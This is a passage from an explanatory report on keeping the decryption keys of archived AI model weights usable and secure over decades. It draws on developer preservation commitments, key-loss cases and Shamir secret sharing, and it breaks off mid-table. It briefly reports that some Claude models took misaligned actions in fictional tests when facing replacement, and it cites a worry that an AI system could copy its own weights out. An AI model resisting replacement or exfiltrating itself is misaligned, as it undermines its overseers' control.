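# Keeping the decryption keys of archived AI model weights usable and controlled as custodians change

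## What an encrypted weight archive is and what its keys do

An encrypted weight archive stores the weights of retired AI models in a form that nobody can read without a key. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and suitable software can run it. A developer that retires a model stops serving it to customers, but the files can stay on disk or tape for as long as somebody looks after them. Because the files are worth stealing, a careful developer encrypts them. The archive is then useful only as long as the files survive and somebody can still use the key.

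Archivists preserve files for decades by keeping several copies in different places and checking them from time to time. Keys are harder to preserve because each extra copy guards against loss but is also one more copy a thief could find. Organisations therefore tend to spread control of an important key over several people, who eventually leave, die or change roles. Key custody means the arrangements that keep a key usable by the right people, and only by them, as those people change. AI developers have published little about how they do this. Most of the evidence comes from fields that have guarded keys for longer: the internet's Domain Name System, certificate authorities (which vouch for the identity of websites), cryptocurrency storage and encrypted elections.

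### The promises to keep retired weights

Preserving old models has become a practical matter because developers have begun to promise it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of every model it deploys for significant internal use from then on, "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". It also promised to interview each model before retirement and store the transcripts with the weights. Anthropic described these measures as a small, low-cost first step. Keeping models available to users is more expensive, and by its account that cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves.

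The wording has since changed. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character and values Anthropic wants its models to have, makes an exception for "extreme cases", such as a legal duty to delete the weights. It adds that Anthropic will try to find a way to preserve the weights even if the company ceases to exist. Both changes matter for keys. A developer can carry out an order to delete an encrypted archive by destroying every copy of its key (cryptographic erasure). An archive can stay usable after its company closes only if somebody outside the company can decrypt it.

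Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but, as it explained in February in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, kept it available to paying users of its chat service and, on request, through its programming interface. The company said it was not committing to do the same for every model. Most retired Claude models will therefore sit unused in storage, perhaps for years. In October 2026, Anthropic still repeated its preservation commitment on its *Model deprecations* page, along with its hope of making past models publicly available again at some point.

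OpenAI made a less formal statement when it withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT in 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted a farewell to the model, saying OpenAI would "proudly keep your weights on a special hard drive" and give them to historians one day, LatestLY reported. The post stated an intention but set no terms. On OpenAI's developer forum, a user named Lify asked the company, in *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, to publish a clear policy on what happens to weights when it deprecates a model.

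Anthropic gave four reasons for its promise to preserve model weights. The first two, which few people dispute, are that some users value a particular model and that researchers want to compare old models with new ones. The third is safety. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took misaligned actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse, and Anthropic thinks that retiring models in ways they find less concerning may reduce the risk. The fourth, which Anthropic called the most speculative, is that models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* (2025), quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who called two of the four reasons "bizarre science fiction" but still wholly favoured archiving weights. The case for archiving therefore doesn't depend on whether models have such preferences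 or experiences.

Mowshowitz supports the commitment but worries that it ties the fate of the models to one company, and he suggests a promise that others will take over the task if Anthropic fails. Tessera and Janus (2025), in *On Deprecations*, writing for the research group Anima Labs, object that "can bring back" differs from "will bring back", and that if nobody ever uses the stored weights, retirement is permanent in practice. Olle Häggström, in *On model weight preservation* (2025), doubts whether some weights should survive at all. He imagines a deployed model that turns out, months later, to have extremely dangerous abilities, say in building biological weapons or attacking computer systems. Keeping its weights might then be reckless, because an outsider could steal them or an AI system could copy them out. He also rejects the safety reason, arguing that if people must adopt a policy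 for fear of provoking an AI, they should not have built that AI.

A reader replying to Häggström proposed storing such a model offline for safety researchers to study, then permanently deleting it on a fixed date. With encryption, a thief who takes only the encrypted files can't read the weights, and the owner can make them permanently unreadable by destroying a key. The dispute then becomes one about how to handle the key. The same arrangement has to let somebody else take over the key, to address Mowshowitz's worry, and make the key hard to take and easy to destroy, to address Häggström's.

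### From the weight files up to the custodians

Suppose a developer keeps 40 retired models of one terabyte each, about the size of a model with 500 billion two-byte parameters. It protects them with one root key, gives seven people the means to use that key together, and wants every model to be readable for 30 years. Forty is a reasonable number, since Anthropic's list shows 19 Claude model identifiers retired between November 2024 and August 2026, with a twentieth due on 30 November 2026. An identifier is a name in the programming interface, so the number of distinct sets of weights may differ.

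The developer builds the protection from the bottom up:

1. For each model, software generates a random data key, the symmetric key that encrypts the weight files themselves. "Symmetric" means that the same key encrypts and decrypts. With the common cipher AES-256 a data key is 256 bits long, or 32 bytes. The software works through the terabyte in chunks and stores a short tag with each one, so that it can later detect damage or tampering.
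2. The developer encrypts each data key under a wrapping key, a key whose only use is to encrypt other keys. A wrapped data key takes up about 40 bytes with a standard method. It can sit next to the weight files, because it is useless to anyone who lacks the wrapping key.
3. At the top stands the root key, the wrapping key on which every archive below it depends. A large organisation might put a layer of intermediate wrapping keys between the root key and the data keys, one for each site or each year. In the example the root key wraps all 40 data keys directly.
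4. The root key stays inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that holds keys and uses them without revealing them. An operator feeds in a wrapped data key and gets back the data key, and the root key never leaves the device.
5. The HSM performs this operation only when enough custodians take part. A custodian is a person who holds something that the root key's use requires, such as a smart card, a safe key, or one of the shares into which secret sharing splits a secret. The smallest number who must act together is the quorum.

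To read a model back, the developer reverses these steps. A quorum of the seven custodians unlocks the HSM, the HSM unwraps one data key, and an ordinary computer uses that key to decrypt one terabyte. The weights never pass through the HSM, which handles short messages and would be very slow at bulk work. During the job, the data key and the decrypted weights are therefore both on a machine with much weaker protection than the root key has.

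In the example, the weights take up 40 terabytes, the 40 wrapped data keys 1,600 bytes, and the root key 32 bytes. Without those 32 bytes nobody can read the rest, because the only known general way around a good cipher is to guess the key. A 256-bit key has 2^256 possible values, about 10^77. A machine that tested a billion billion keys every second would need some 10^51 years on average to find the right one. A large quantum computer could in theory cut the search to around 2^128 steps, which is still far too many to be practical. A developer that has lost its root key and every backup of it therefore has no better chance of reading the weights than a thief who stole the archive without the key.

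Because the keys are so much smaller than the weights, changing who has access also takes little work. When the developer moves to a new root key, the HSM decrypts each data key with the old root key and encrypts it under the new one, which is called rewrapping. This processes 1,600 bytes and leaves the 40 terabytes of encrypted weights unchanged, including any copies on tape in a distant vault. Replacing a single custodian can take even less work, since the developer may only need to issue a new card or new shares and can keep the same root key.

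Rewrapping is useful mainly because no model has to pass through a computer in readable form, and staff don't have to fetch and replace every offline copy. It also saves computing time, but re-encrypting all 40 terabytes would take a computer only about eleven hours at one gigabyte per second.

Rewrapping its data keys lets a developer control who can obtain them from then on, but the developer can't recall a key that someone has already copied. An administrator who kept a data key from an earlier restoration, along with a copy of the encrypted files, can read that model permanently, whatever happens to the root key. Old wrapped data keys are a smaller problem. They stay usable for as long as any copy of the old root key exists, so the developer has to destroy every copy of that key to complete the change.

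If the developer loses every copy of a model's wrapped data key, it loses that model, even if the root key is still usable. The archive therefore needs as many copies of the wrapped keys as of the weight files. It also needs a record of the cipher, chunk size and file format the software used, which people must be able to read in 30 years without help from anyone who wrote it.

### Why losing a decryption key is worse than losing a signing key

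Much of the published experience with guarding keys over many years concerns signing keys rather than decryption keys. The holder of a private signing key uses it to sign data, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the data came from the holder and has not changed. Signing does not hide the data, whereas a decryption key is needed to read encrypted data.

The difference is clearest when a key is lost. *DNSSEC Key Restore* (Obser and Pels, 2025) covers this case for DNSSEC, the system of signatures that protects the Domain Name System, the internet's directory of names and addresses. Obser and Pels work at RIPE NCC, the internet registry for Europe and its neighbouring regions. Their text is an Internet-Draft of October 2025, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force and not an agreed standard. They consider an operator whose private key has become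 unusable through hardware failure, natural disaster, operator error or malicious action. The operator cannot restore the key, but it can restore the key's function using only a backup of its signed zone, the part of the directory that it runs. An ordinary backup is enough because the zone is effectively public data.

The recovery they describe is mostly a matter of waiting in the right order. The old signatures remain valid after the key has gone, typically for many days. The operator first makes sure that its signing software will not delete them, then publishes a new public key beside the old one. Servers around the world keep temporary copies of such records, so the operator must let the old copies expire before it relies on the new key. The minimum wait is

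$$I_{pub} = D_{prp} + TTL_{key},$$

where $D_{prp}$ is the time a change takes to reach all of the operator's own servers and $TTL_{key}$ is how long others may keep a copy of the key records. With a delay of one hour and a lifetime of one day (illustrative figures), that is 25 hours. The operator then signs the zone afresh with the new key, and leaves the old public key in place until the old signatures have expired from everyone's copies too. If the lost key was the one that the level above in the directory vouches for, the operator must also have that level publish a record of the replacement. Obser and Pels warn that haste is the real danger here, because a badly ordered change can cause the outage that the operator is trying to avoid.

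This works when the data was readable all along and somebody can vouch for the new key. The second condition can fail even for signatures. Obser and Pels exclude the root zone, the top of the directory, because distributing a new starting point of trust takes considerably longer than the old signatures remain valid.

An archive of encrypted weights meets neither condition. If the hypothetical developer loses all use of its root key in year 12, it still has 40 terabytes of undamaged files, but they are indistinguishable from random noise. More backups of these files do not help. No authority can appoint a replacement key, because the information needed to decrypt the files existed only in the old one. The loss may also go unnoticed until somebody tries to use the key, whereas an operator who can no longer sign has a deadline within days or weeks.

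Theft of a data key is also worse than theft of a signing key. The owner of a stolen signing key can revoke it and tell others to trust a new one, but revocation can't stop a thief who has a data key and the matching encrypted files from decrypting them.

Experience with signing keys therefore carries over only partly to weight archives. Methods for generating keys under supervision, storing them in HSMs and requiring several people to act together transfer fairly well, since they do not depend on what the key is for. Judgements about acceptable loss do not transfer. Obser and Pels point out that HSMs are built to prevent backups, and that some operators keep the only copy of the private key on one server, which it may never leave. They call this a risk, but a signer can survive it. They also note that splitting a key into shares is hard for small and medium-sized teams, and that it fails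 once too many shareholders are unavailable. Such a failure would give a signer a difficult week, whereas the archive would lose all 40 models.

### What the guidance covers and what developers have disclosed

In *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (April 2024), government security agencies jointly advise organisations to encrypt sensitive AI information, such as model weights, at rest and to store the encryption keys in a hardware security module (HSM) "for later on-demand decryption". *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the American research organisation RAND, also recommends encrypting weights at rest and in transit, using hardware-based encryption, and restricting access to authorised staff.

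Both give advice on protecting systems in use from attackers. RAND matches each control for weights to the threats it reduces, which are model theft, model extraction and weaknesses in access control. Those threats do not include a developer losing access to its own archive. A developer could follow the advice exactly and still keep its only root key in a single HSM with a single administrator, then lose everything if either failed. The advice on HSMs is sound, but it does not cover keeping keys usable for the 30 years.

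Developers have disclosed much less than the agencies recommend. Anthropic does not mention encryption, keys or custodians in its November 2025 commitment, the preservation passage in its constitution, the Opus 3 update or its deprecations page. These documents leave open whether the retired weights have their own keys or share the general protection of the company's storage, how many people would have to act together to restore a model, and whether anybody has recently tried. Anthropic does say, in a summary of its voluntary commitments, that the Frontier Compliance Framework it published in December 2025 covers how it protects model weights, but protecting weights from theft is a different task from keeping them readable after the people who encrypted them have gone. Altman's mention of a "special hard drive" is vaguer still and doesn't indicate whether the drive is encrypted.

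Some of this silence is reasonable, because a published list of custodians or the location of an HSM would help an attacker. Developers could reveal other facts with little risk, such as that a quorum exists, that the key has a backup at a second site, or when staff last decrypted an archived model and checked that it ran. Without such facts, an outsider can verify that a developer has made a promise but has to trust that the developer could still keep it.

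## Documented cases of lost keys and what caused them

The best-documented losses of keys come from cryptocurrency companies and electronic elections, where a loss is hard to hide for long. Customers ask for their coins back, and election authorities have to announce a result by a fixed date. A company that loses the key to its own old backups may never tell anyone, so the public cases show how people lose keys but not how often.

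Cryptocurrency keys are signing keys, but losing one is as permanent as losing a decryption key. The network lets an owner spend coins only if the payment is signed with the private key that matches the coins' address.

### One person with sole control: QuadrigaCX

QuadrigaCX was a Canadian cryptocurrency exchange that held its clients' money and coins between trades. On 14 January 2019 it announced that Gerald Cotten, its co-founder and chief executive, had died in India the month before. By 5 February it had stopped operating and filed for protection from its creditors, who included more than 76,000 clients. According to the explanation that spread in 2019, only Cotten had known the passwords to the company's offline wallets, so the coins still existed but nobody could move them.

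If there were nothing more to the case, Quadriga would be the plainest example of loss through a sole holder. According to the Ontario Securities Commission's *QuadrigaCX*, Cotten did have sole control from 2016 of a company that handled over a billion dollars and more than five million units of cryptocurrency, with no proper books and no internal oversight. The Commission is the financial regulator of the province where about 40% of the clients lived, and its staff spent about ten months examining trading records and blockchain data and interviewing witnesses.

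The staff nevertheless rejected lost passwords as the main cause. Clients lost at least C$169 million, and the staff attributed about C$115 million of that to Cotten's trading on his own platform. He opened accounts under false names, credited them with money and coins that did not exist, and traded with real clients. When prices moved against him, he covered the real losses with other clients' deposits. He lost another C$28 million by trading client assets on three outside platforms without telling the clients. Together these two amounts make up about 85% of the clients' losses. He also took millions to pay for his lifestyle. Ernst & Young, the bankruptcy trustee, recovered or identified C$46 million.

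The staff found that in its last months Quadriga had almost no assets left and used new deposits to pay other clients' withdrawals. A backup of every password would therefore have opened wallets with little in them. No tribunal or court has tested these findings, which the staff presented as their view of the evidence. They saw no practical way to bring a case against a dead man and a bankrupt company, so nobody has argued Cotten's side. But their figures rest partly on public blockchain data, which others can check.

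Cotten had sole control of the wallets and no successor who could open them, so if they had been full, his death could have locked them permanently. Because nobody else could see what they held, a claim of lost keys was also a believable explanation for missing money. Quadriga's clients could not check its false assurances about how it stored their assets.

Investigating a lost key would be harder for model weights than for cryptocurrency. A blockchain records every movement of coins, so anyone can see whether they have left an address. Copying a weight archive leaves the original files in place, and no public ledger records the copy. If the only administrator of a developer's root key announced that it was lost, outsiders could not tell whether that was true, whether the administrator had sold the decrypted weights first, or whether the key still existed and somebody preferred not to use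 it. A second person who could use the key independently would remove much of that doubt.

### Three trustees, all of them needed: the IACR election

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the academic society of people who design and break ciphers, held an election in 2025 for president, vice-president, treasurer, secretary and three directors (IACR, 2025). It ran the vote on Helios, an electronic voting system that lets people verify the count mathematically. Members could vote from 17 October to 16 November, according to Briefly's *Cryptology association lost key needed to run its election*.

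The three members of the election committee acted as trustees. Each held part of the key material, and all three had to take part in decrypting the result. The association said this was meant to prevent any two trustees from colluding to determine the outcome or read individual votes (statement forwarded to a cryptography mailing list by Gutmann, 2025, in *When your security is too secure*).

Helios never assembles a whole key. Trustee $i$ picks a private number $x_i$ and publishes $g^{x_i}$, where $g$ is a fixed public number and all the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. Voters' software encrypts ballots under the product of the three published values, $h = g^{x_1+x_2+x_3}$. The encrypted count for one candidate then takes the form

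$$(a, b) = (g^r,\; g^m h^r),$$

where $m$ is the number of votes and $r$ is a random number that nobody needs to know. To open it, each trustee computes $a^{x_i}$, the trustee's decryption share, and hands it over. Dividing $b$ by all three shares leaves $g^m$. Since $m$ is at most a few thousand, a computer can find it by trying every value. If the third share is missing, the division leaves $g^m \cdot g^{r x_3}$, and without $x_3$ nobody can distinguish that from a random number. Two shares out of three don't give two thirds of the result, or even a rough count.

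On 21 November the association told its members that it could not finish the election because one trustee had "irretrievably lost" a private key. It called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". According to heise online's *WTF*, the trustee was Moti Yung, a researcher at Google, and each trustee had generated their own pair of keys. No central copy existed, so the key could not be recovered. The ballots were intact and the other two trustees still had their keys, but the association described getting the result as "technically impossible".

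The IACR declared a new election at once. Schneier (2025) reported in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that any two of the three trustees would be able to decrypt the new result. Yung resigned as trustee, and Michel Abdalla, whose term as president was ending that year, replaced him for the rerun. According to Turner, a sub-editor at the technology news site Digit, the association also promised trustees clearer written procedures for handling their keys.

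As a reader of Schneier's blog pointed out, the new rule lets two trustees collude, which the old rule prevented. The old rule was reasonable for an election, because collusion could have corrupted the result without anyone noticing. A lost key was obvious at once, and the association only had to repeat a month-long vote.

A developer has to take the risk of lockout more seriously than the IACR did, because it can't recover an archive once the keys are lost, whereas the IACR could rerun its vote. Theft is also serious, because nobody can recall stolen weights. The developer therefore needs both spare custodians and a quorum large enough to resist collusion, and it needs them for much longer. The IACR's three trustees had to look after their keys for about as long as the vote lasted, and one of them failed to. In the example of the 40 archived models, the custodians have to manage for 30 years,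 about 360 times as long, and they are unlikely to be better at handling keys than a committee of cryptographers.

### Three devices that failed together: Basel-Stadt

In March 2026 the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt lost access to an encrypted ballot box although it had spare devices to open it with. Swiss citizens abroad and people with disabilities had been able to vote online there since May 2023, according to a question in the cantonal parliament, the Grosser Rat Basel-Stadt's *Interpellation Nr. 24 (März 2026) betreffend «USB-Gate»* (2026). About 10,300 citizens abroad could vote online in the national votes of 8 March. The electronic ballot box held 2,048 votes when it closed at noon on 7 March.

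The canton's State Chancellery, which was responsible for the count, needed PIN-protected USB sticks to decrypt the votes. Government spokesman Marco Greiner said that staff had entered the correct code on all three sticks, but none had worked. He said the people involved had used the procedure successfully countless times before, according to Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026). IT experts also tried several times and failed, and the chancellery suspended its efforts, according to PCtipp's *E-Voting-Panne im Kanton Basel-Stadt* (2026). It left open the possibility of counting the votes until 21 March, the last date on which it could publish the result.

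The votes had not been counted by that date. The authorities were not worried that the lost votes would change the result, since the roughly 1,800 that had arrived by the Friday made up 3.4% of the turnout at that point. Balthasar Glättli, a Green member of parliament, argued that a very close result would have forced officials to repeat the vote. On 17 March the cantonal government accepted one voter's complaint that it had violated her political rights. She also wanted it to rule on the chancellery's duty of care, but the Federal Supreme Court found her appeal inadmissible. Basel-Stadt's online voting was still suspended on 30 November, when Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026) reported the court's decision. Five other cantons had used theirs the day before.

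The cause is still partly unknown. The Federal Chancellery, which licenses electronic voting in the cantons, traced the failure to irregularities in how the canton had handled the sticks and found no connection with the voting system, which Swiss Post supplies. "Irregularities" could mean anything from a wrongly recorded PIN to a missed step in preparing the devices. Swissinfo reported that the cantonal prosecutors' digital crime unit had found indications of possible electoral fraud, which the prosecutors called an initial suspicion. The canton also ordered an external investigation. As at Quadriga, nobody could unlock the contents, so observers could not tell from them whether the failure was accidental or intentional.

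Other cantons' precautions are more informative than the official wording. According to PCtipp's *Zulassungen für die Abstimmung vom 14. Juni 2026 erteilt* (2026), St Gallen, Graubünden and Thurgau decided to use additional types of storage media, revised their checklists so that staff could not skip a step, and tightened the rule that two people must carry out each operation together. Identical backups can all fail from the same cause, and using different types of media reduces that risk. If the sticks were copies of one another, as Greiner's words suggest, one working stick would have been enough. If each stick had an independent 1% chance of failing, all three would fail together one time in a million. But if one skipped step could spoil all three, they would fail together as often as somebody skipped that step.

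An archive's backups can fail from a shared cause in the same way. A developer might keep its root key in HSMs at three sites, but buy the same model for all three and have one team set them up in one afternoon from the same instructions. The separate sites protect the key against a fire, but not against an error in the instructions or a PIN that the team wrote down wrongly.

Public-key encryption needs only the public key to encrypt, so Basel-Stadt's ballot box could keep accepting votes without a working private key to decrypt them. The chancellery announced its difficulty on Friday 6 March, and the ballot box stayed open until noon the next day. About 1,800 votes had come in by Friday, so some 250 people may have voted after the canton knew that it might not be able to read their ballots. An archive built on public-key encryption could also keep taking in newly retired models for years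 after its owner had lost the private key. The 40-model archive has a slight advantage because its root key is symmetric. The HSM needs that key to wrap each new data key, so a loss would show up when the next model retired.

### Old wallets after a migration: Prime Trust

Prime Trust began in 2016 as a trust company for ordinary financial assets and later stored cryptocurrency for other companies and their customers. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware described it as one of the cryptocurrency industry's largest participants before its collapse. Of the four cases, this one most resembles an archive that changes custodians, because the company replaced both its storage system and its management before it discovered the loss.

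In March 2018 the company created a set of cold-storage wallets, whose keys stay offline, for bitcoin, ether and related tokens. It called one of them the 98f Wallet, after the last characters of its address. People who approved payments from this wallet had to physically hold hand-held hardware devices, the company wrote in the bankruptcy filing that 404 Media quoted. Wallet owners usually protect against losing such a device with a seed phrase, a list of words from which a new device can regenerate the same keys. Whoever sets up the wallet writes the words down and stores them somewhere safe, so the wallet stays usable as long as somebody has either the device or the words.

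Prime Trust later moved its customers' assets to Fireblocks, a commercial platform for storing cryptocurrency. The old wallets still existed, since blockchain addresses never expire, and the company marked them as inactive. New management then took over. According to a court petition by Nevada's regulator, reported by Fortune (2023), the company reintroduced the old wallets to customers in January 2021 and found around December 2021 that it could not access them.

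For up to eleven months, then, customers could have been using wallets that their provider could not open. Sending coins to an address does not require its private key, so deposits would have looked normal, and only a payment out of the wallet would have revealed the problem. 404 Media put the amount locked in the wallet at $38.9 million. The company still had no access when it filed for bankruptcy on 14 August 2023, and it gave the loss as one reason for its failure, along with problems of spending oversight and regulation. In November 2025, the administrator of the bankruptcy plan was still asking some customers for more information about their claims, according to Stretto, which hosts the case's website.

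The cause of the loss is less certain. Fortune noted that the regulator's petition gave no reason, and the company's description of devices and seed phrases suggests that someone lost or discarded one or both. The migration probably didn't destroy anything by itself, but it took the keys out of use, so they no longer seemed to matter, and some of the people who had set them up left. Scott Purcell, the former chief executive, left with several members of his team to start another company. Someone clearing out a safe after that might have seen old devices and a list of words with no obvious purpose. This is a guess about Prime Trust, but it is a realistic description of how an office treats equipment it has marked inactive.

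The same thing could happen to the weight archive after a change of root key. The developer rewraps its 40 data keys, stores the new versions with the online copies of the weights, and retires the old HSM. A tape in a distant vault still carries the data keys wrapped under the old root key, so reading its weights now requires a separate file of the rewrapped keys. Suppose that ten years later the online copies are lost and a new team fetches the tape. If nobody recorded the change, the team will find 40 wrapped keys that no HSM can open, and may conclude that the models are gone even though a usable set of keys is in another building.

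### What the failures have in common

People die, lose things, skip steps and leave companies, and a developer should expect all of this within 30 years. In each case, these events became serious because there was no independent second means of access. Quadriga had no second person, the IACR had no spare trustee, Basel-Stadt's spare sticks failed along with the rest, and if Prime Trust's seed phrases still existed, nobody could produce them. People also need to test the second means of access from time to time, because neither deposits nor new votes would have revealed that access was lost.

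Keys are also lost when someone deletes them, either deliberately or by mistake, as when a cloud customer deletes a wrapping key that old backups still depend on. None of the four cases clearly illustrates this cause.

| Cause | Case | What failed | What people got back | Equivalent in a weight archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole holder | QuadrigaCX, as people understood it in 2019 | The only person with the passwords died. Investigators later attributed most of the losses to his fraud. | C$46 million recovered or identified, against losses of at least C$169 million | One administrator has the only working credential for the root key |
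| Quorum without slack | IACR election, 2025 | One of three trustees lost a key, and all three had to take part | No result; members had to vote again | Every custodian must act, so one absence locks the archive |
| Lost or unusable device or password | Basel-Stadt, 2026; probably also Prime Trust | Three USB sticks failed together; signing devices or seed phrases went missing | None of the 2,048 votes; no access to Prime Trust's wallet when it filed for bankruptcy | Backup HSMs or smart cards share one fault or one wrongly recorded PIN |
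| Faulty migration | Prime Trust, 2021 | The company put old wallets back into use without being able to open them | As above | Some copies still depend on a root key that the developer has retired |
| Deletion | None of the four | Somebody destroys the last copy of a key, by mistake or on purpose | Nothing, if no copy survives | The developer deletes the root key or the only copies of a wrapped data key |

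## Splitting one key among several people

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to divide a secret into n shares so that any k of them are enough to recover it, while any k − 1 give no information about it. A developer with seven custodians could split its root key this way to avoid having a sole holder. If it gave each custodian a full copy instead, any of them could read all 40 models alone, and a thief could steal the key from any of the seven.

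Cutting the key into pieces doesn't enforce a quorum. Seven pieces of a 256-bit key are about 37 bits each, so six custodians who pooled theirs would have about 140 billion values left to try, which a computer can do within hours. The developer would also need all seven pieces to use the key. Padlocks can enforce a quorum, but they soon become impractical. Shamir quotes a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They need 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. Seven custodians with a quorum of five would need 35 locks, and each would carry 15 keys, whereas in Shamir's scheme each custodian keeps one number.

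### One point on a curve for each custodian

Two points determine a line, three determine a parabola, and in general k points determine exactly one polynomial of degree k − 1 or less. Shamir makes the secret the polynomial's value at x = 0 and gives each custodian its value at a different nonzero x.

Suppose the secret is 13 and any three of five custodians should be able to recover it. The dealer, meaning the person or device that splits the secret, works modulo 31. This means keeping only the remainder after division by 31, so every result lies between 0 and 30. The dealer picks two random numbers, here 10 and 2, and forms

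$$f(x) = 13 + 10x + 2x^2 \pmod{31}.$$

Custodian 1 receives f(1) = 25. Custodian 2 receives f(2) = 41 − 31 = 10. Custodians 3, 4 and 5 receive 30, 23 and 20. The dealer then destroys the polynomial.

To recover the secret, three custodians multiply their shares by fixed numbers and add the results. The multiplier for the custodian at point $x_i$ depends only on which points are taking part:

$$\lambda_i = \prod_{j \neq i} \frac{x_j}{x_j - x_i}.$$

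For custodians 1, 2 and 3 the multipliers are 3, −3 and 1, which gives

$$3 \cdot 25 - 3 \cdot 10 + 30 = 75 = 2 \cdot 31 + 13.$$

The remainder is 13, which is the secret. Custodians 1, 4 and 5 would use the multipliers 12, 19 and 1 (division also works modulo a prime). They would get 757, which also leaves a remainder of 13.

Custodians 1 and 2 alone can compute only 3 · 25 − 3 · 10 = 45, which is 14 modulo 31. They know that the secret is 14 plus the third share, modulo 31. A third share of 0 would make the secret 14, a share of 1 would make it 15, and so on through all 31 possibilities. These are equally likely because the dealer chose the coefficients at random. The two custodians therefore know no more about the secret than a stranger does, and no amount of computing power can help them. This guarantee is stronger than that of a cipher, which is safe only because guessing takes too long.

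The guarantee depends on the coefficients being random. *Sharing Secrets Among Friends* (Schneier, 1992) warns that if any of them are not, the scheme is only as good as the generator that produced them. If the dealer's software always used 10 and 2, custodian 1 could subtract their sum, 12, from the share of 25 and recover the secret alone.

A real root key needs a much larger prime, or the dealer can cut the key into blocks and share each block separately. Shamir calculated that 16-bit arithmetic is enough for up to 64,000 shares. Each share is about as long as the key, so a share of a 256-bit root key is about 32 bytes and fits on a smart card or a slip of paper. A developer can also give one person several shares. In Shamir's example, a company's president holds three shares, each vice-president two and each other executive one, and any three shares are enough to sign a cheque. In an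 archive, if a person with two or three shares lost or sold them, the effect would be the same as if two or three people with one share each had done so.

### Finding out that a share is wrong

Shamir's calculation gives an answer even when a share is wrong. If custodian 3 misreads 30 as 29, the sum comes to 74 and the "secret" is 12, and nothing in the calculation reveals the error. An archive would notice because the tags stored with the encrypted data would not match, but the tags can't show whose share was at fault. If the quorum is five and six custodians attend, staff can leave out one share at a time until the key works, but they can't do this with only five. A mistake by the dealer is more dangerous, because custodians could store their shares perfectly for ten years before anyone learned that the shares did not fit together.

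Verifiable secret sharing lets each custodian check a share on the day it arrives. In the scheme that Feldman, in *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing*, proposed, the dealer publishes a disguised version of the polynomial. The disguise is the one Helios used in the IACR's election: raise a fixed public number g to the secret value. With a g whose powers repeat every 31 steps, the dealer in the example publishes $g^{13}$, $g^{10}$ and $g^{2}$. Custodian 3 then checks whether

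$$g^{30} = g^{13} \cdot (g^{10})^3 \cdot (g^{2})^9 = g^{61}.$$

This holds because 30 and 61 have the same remainder modulo 31. A custodian who had received 29 would see a mismatch at once. According to *Feldman's Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority* (Chen and Lindell, 2024), verifiable sharing guarantees that all parties hold valid and consistent shares even if the dealer is malicious.

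The drawback for an archive is that $g^{13}$ is now public. With realistic numbers, nobody today can work backwards from it to the secret, but a large quantum computer could. Anyone who had kept the published values could then calculate the root key without any custodian's help. Torben Pedersen's version avoids this by multiplying each published value by a second random power, so that the published values are consistent with every possible secret. *Secure Archival is Hard... Really Hard* (Smith, Tabassum and colleagues, 2024) favours Pedersen's version where confidentiality has to last. With that version, an attacker with a quantum computer could pass off a false share as genuine but could not calculate the key from the published values, which is the less harmful failure for an archive.

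A developer that trusts its dealer, for instance because the dealer is its own HSM, can often use a simpler method. It can record a cryptographic checksum of each share, which custodians can use to confirm that a share is undamaged. A matching checksum doesn't mean the dealer split the key correctly, so the developer would have to test that by recombining some shares before relying on them.

### Why developers split the key and not the weights

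Shamir's method works on any data, so a developer could skip encryption and split the 40 terabytes of weights directly, leaving no cipher to break. Smith and colleagues explain that somebody might want to do this because nobody has proved that any practical cipher will stay secure, and several once-trusted ciphers have failed. An attacker can also steal encrypted files now and keep them until the cipher breaks, and re-encrypting the archive later doesn't protect the stolen copy.

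Splitting the archive itself takes a lot of storage because each share has to be as large as the archive. Smith and colleagues note that this is provably unavoidable for perfect secrecy. With a quorum of five, seven shares of the example archive would survive the loss of any two and take up 280 terabytes. Three ordinary encrypted copies also survive the loss of any two but take up 120 terabytes. Splitting only the root key among seven people adds 224 bytes.

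An AI developer could afford to store the extra 160 terabytes, but the data transfer needed to refresh the shares would be a greater burden. Holders have to refresh their shares from time to time to make stolen shares useless, and in the usual method every holder sends every other holder a message as large as a share. With seven shares, the messages total 1,344 bytes for the root key but 1,680 terabytes for the weights, which would take more than 19 days of continuous transfer at one gigabyte per second.

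Smith and colleagues consider far bigger archives, such as the 80-petabyte one at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which is 2,000 times the size of the example and would take more than six months just to read. For 40 retired models, splitting the weights into shares would be expensive and slow but possible. It would protect against a future break of AES-256, but only for weights that had never leaked in any other form.

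Smith and colleagues also describe a cheaper method, AONT-RS, that needs no separate custody of keys. The software encrypts the data with a random key, masks that key with a checksum of the whole encrypted file, and spreads the result over several storage sites. Anyone who collects enough of the pieces can work out the key. The example would take up about 56 terabytes if spread over seven sites, with any five enough to recover the data. Custody would then pass to whoever runs the storage sites, and they may be fewer people than there are sites. If the cipher or the checksum ever failed, a thief could read data from a single piece.

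### How many custodians, and how large a quorum

A quorum can fail in two ways: too few custodians are available, or enough of them are dishonest to use the key without permission. Suppose each custodian is unreachable with probability p at the moment the developer needs the key, and dishonest with probability q. If the custodians are independent of one another, then

$$P_{\text{lockout}} = \sum_{j=n-k+1}^{n} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j}, \qquad P_{\text{collusion}} = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} q^j (1-q)^{n-j}.$$

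Here $\binom{n}{j}$ is the number of ways to choose j people out of n. If two of three custodians are needed and p = 10%, the archive is locked when two or all three are unreachable, which has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%. The table uses illustrative values of p = 10% and q = 5%.

| Quorum | Too few custodians reachable | Enough dishonest custodians to collude |
|---|---|---|
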